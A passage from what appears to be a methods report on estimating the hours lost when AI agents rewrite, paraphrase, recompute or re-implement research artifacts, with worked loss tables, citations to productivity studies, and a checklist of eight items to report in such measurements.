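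Narrowing the range may not be worth the effort. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) addresses this question in healthcare. In this report's example, choosing rewriting is a mistake in slightly more than one trial in ten. Averaged over all trials, the mistake wastes roughly 20 hours for a team with 100 packages, so even perfect knowledge of every input would save that team only about 20 hours. A team with 10,000 packages could justify about 2,000 hours of further measurement.

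Published comparisons can also give a clear answer despite wide ranges. Lijo recalculated the GDPval result without assuming that an expert redoes every rejected piece of work from scratch. Depending on how much repair is needed, work with GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 3.56 times as fast as work without it. AI saves time across this whole range, provided that the reviewers miss nothing important. Zellinger and Thomson similarly find that the best choice of model often stays the same over a wide range of error costs.

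### Choosing an operation for each artifact

A team can treat different parts of a package differently. Paraphrasing suits the report because nobody can re-implement an argument, and a checker can compare the paraphrase with a list of claims and insights. Someone still has to check the important claims against the data.

For the results table, it is usually better for the team to recompute the numbers from the training logs with its own short program. According to *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026), prompting, understanding and repairing an AI-written spreadsheet should take less time than building one from scratch. The agent's table could easily fail that test, because averaging 16 runs takes only minutes. If the team doesn't trust the logs either, it has to rerun the experiment.

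Re-implementation suits small programs, which are easy to describe completely and quick to check. Suppose it produces 2 failures and 1 silent error across 100 short programs, and checking takes an hour per apparent success. The loss is 2 × 50 + 1 × 70 + 98 × 1 = 268 hours, compared with 525 for the code errors from rewriting. For large programs, re-implementation is likely to lose more than rewriting, since agents that translated whole projects did far worse on the largest ones. A light edit with thorough fuzzing is probably the better choice for those programs.

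If all 100 packages contain short programs, the combined loss might be:

| Artifact | Operation | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Paraphrase | 300 |
| Table | Recompute, at 1 hour each | 100 |
| Program | Re-implement | 268 |
| **All** | | **668 (13.4%)** |

This is less than the 825 hours for rewriting everything, assuming the paraphraser drops as many qualifiers and insights as the rewriter did. The team also needs to allow time to make the parts agree again, for example to find out why the new program gives an accuracy of 72.5% if the paraphrased report still gives 72.8%.

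These totals measure only lost value, so the team should first rule out any operation that leaves too much risk.

### What to report

A loss of 16.5% means little without the conditions behind it. A report of the measurement should include at least these eight items:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Artifacts sampled | 100 packages chosen at random from 640, with programs of 50 to 2,000 lines |
| Rewriter | The model and version, or the person's experience in the field |
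| Instruction | The full prompt, including whether it asked for light or heavy changes |
| Checks | 2,000 fuzzing inputs per program, and two experts comparing every claim |
| Reference point | The unchanged originals, worth 5,000 hours |
| Noise floor | Two measurements of the same originals differed by 40 hours |
| Silent error rate | 6 in 100, with a 95% interval from 2% to 13% |
| Largest single loss | 190 hours, after the rewriter deleted a warning about model size |

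The report should also explain how it averages the losses. If one package loses 5 of its 10 hours and another loses 9 of 90, the average of the two percentages is 30%, but the team has lost only 14% of its total hours. In Lijo's reanalysis of METR's data on experienced programmers, AI tools slowed them down by 19% or 24%, depending on the kind of average.

An estimate should list the largest single loss separately, because a total can hide it, especially when a few packages are worth much more than the rest. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their time estimates leave out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes. When they asked experts to grade GPT-5's failures by severity, about 3% were catastrophic, meaning the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if used. An evaluator who finds even one such case should describe what happened, so that readers can judge whether it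 could happen to them.
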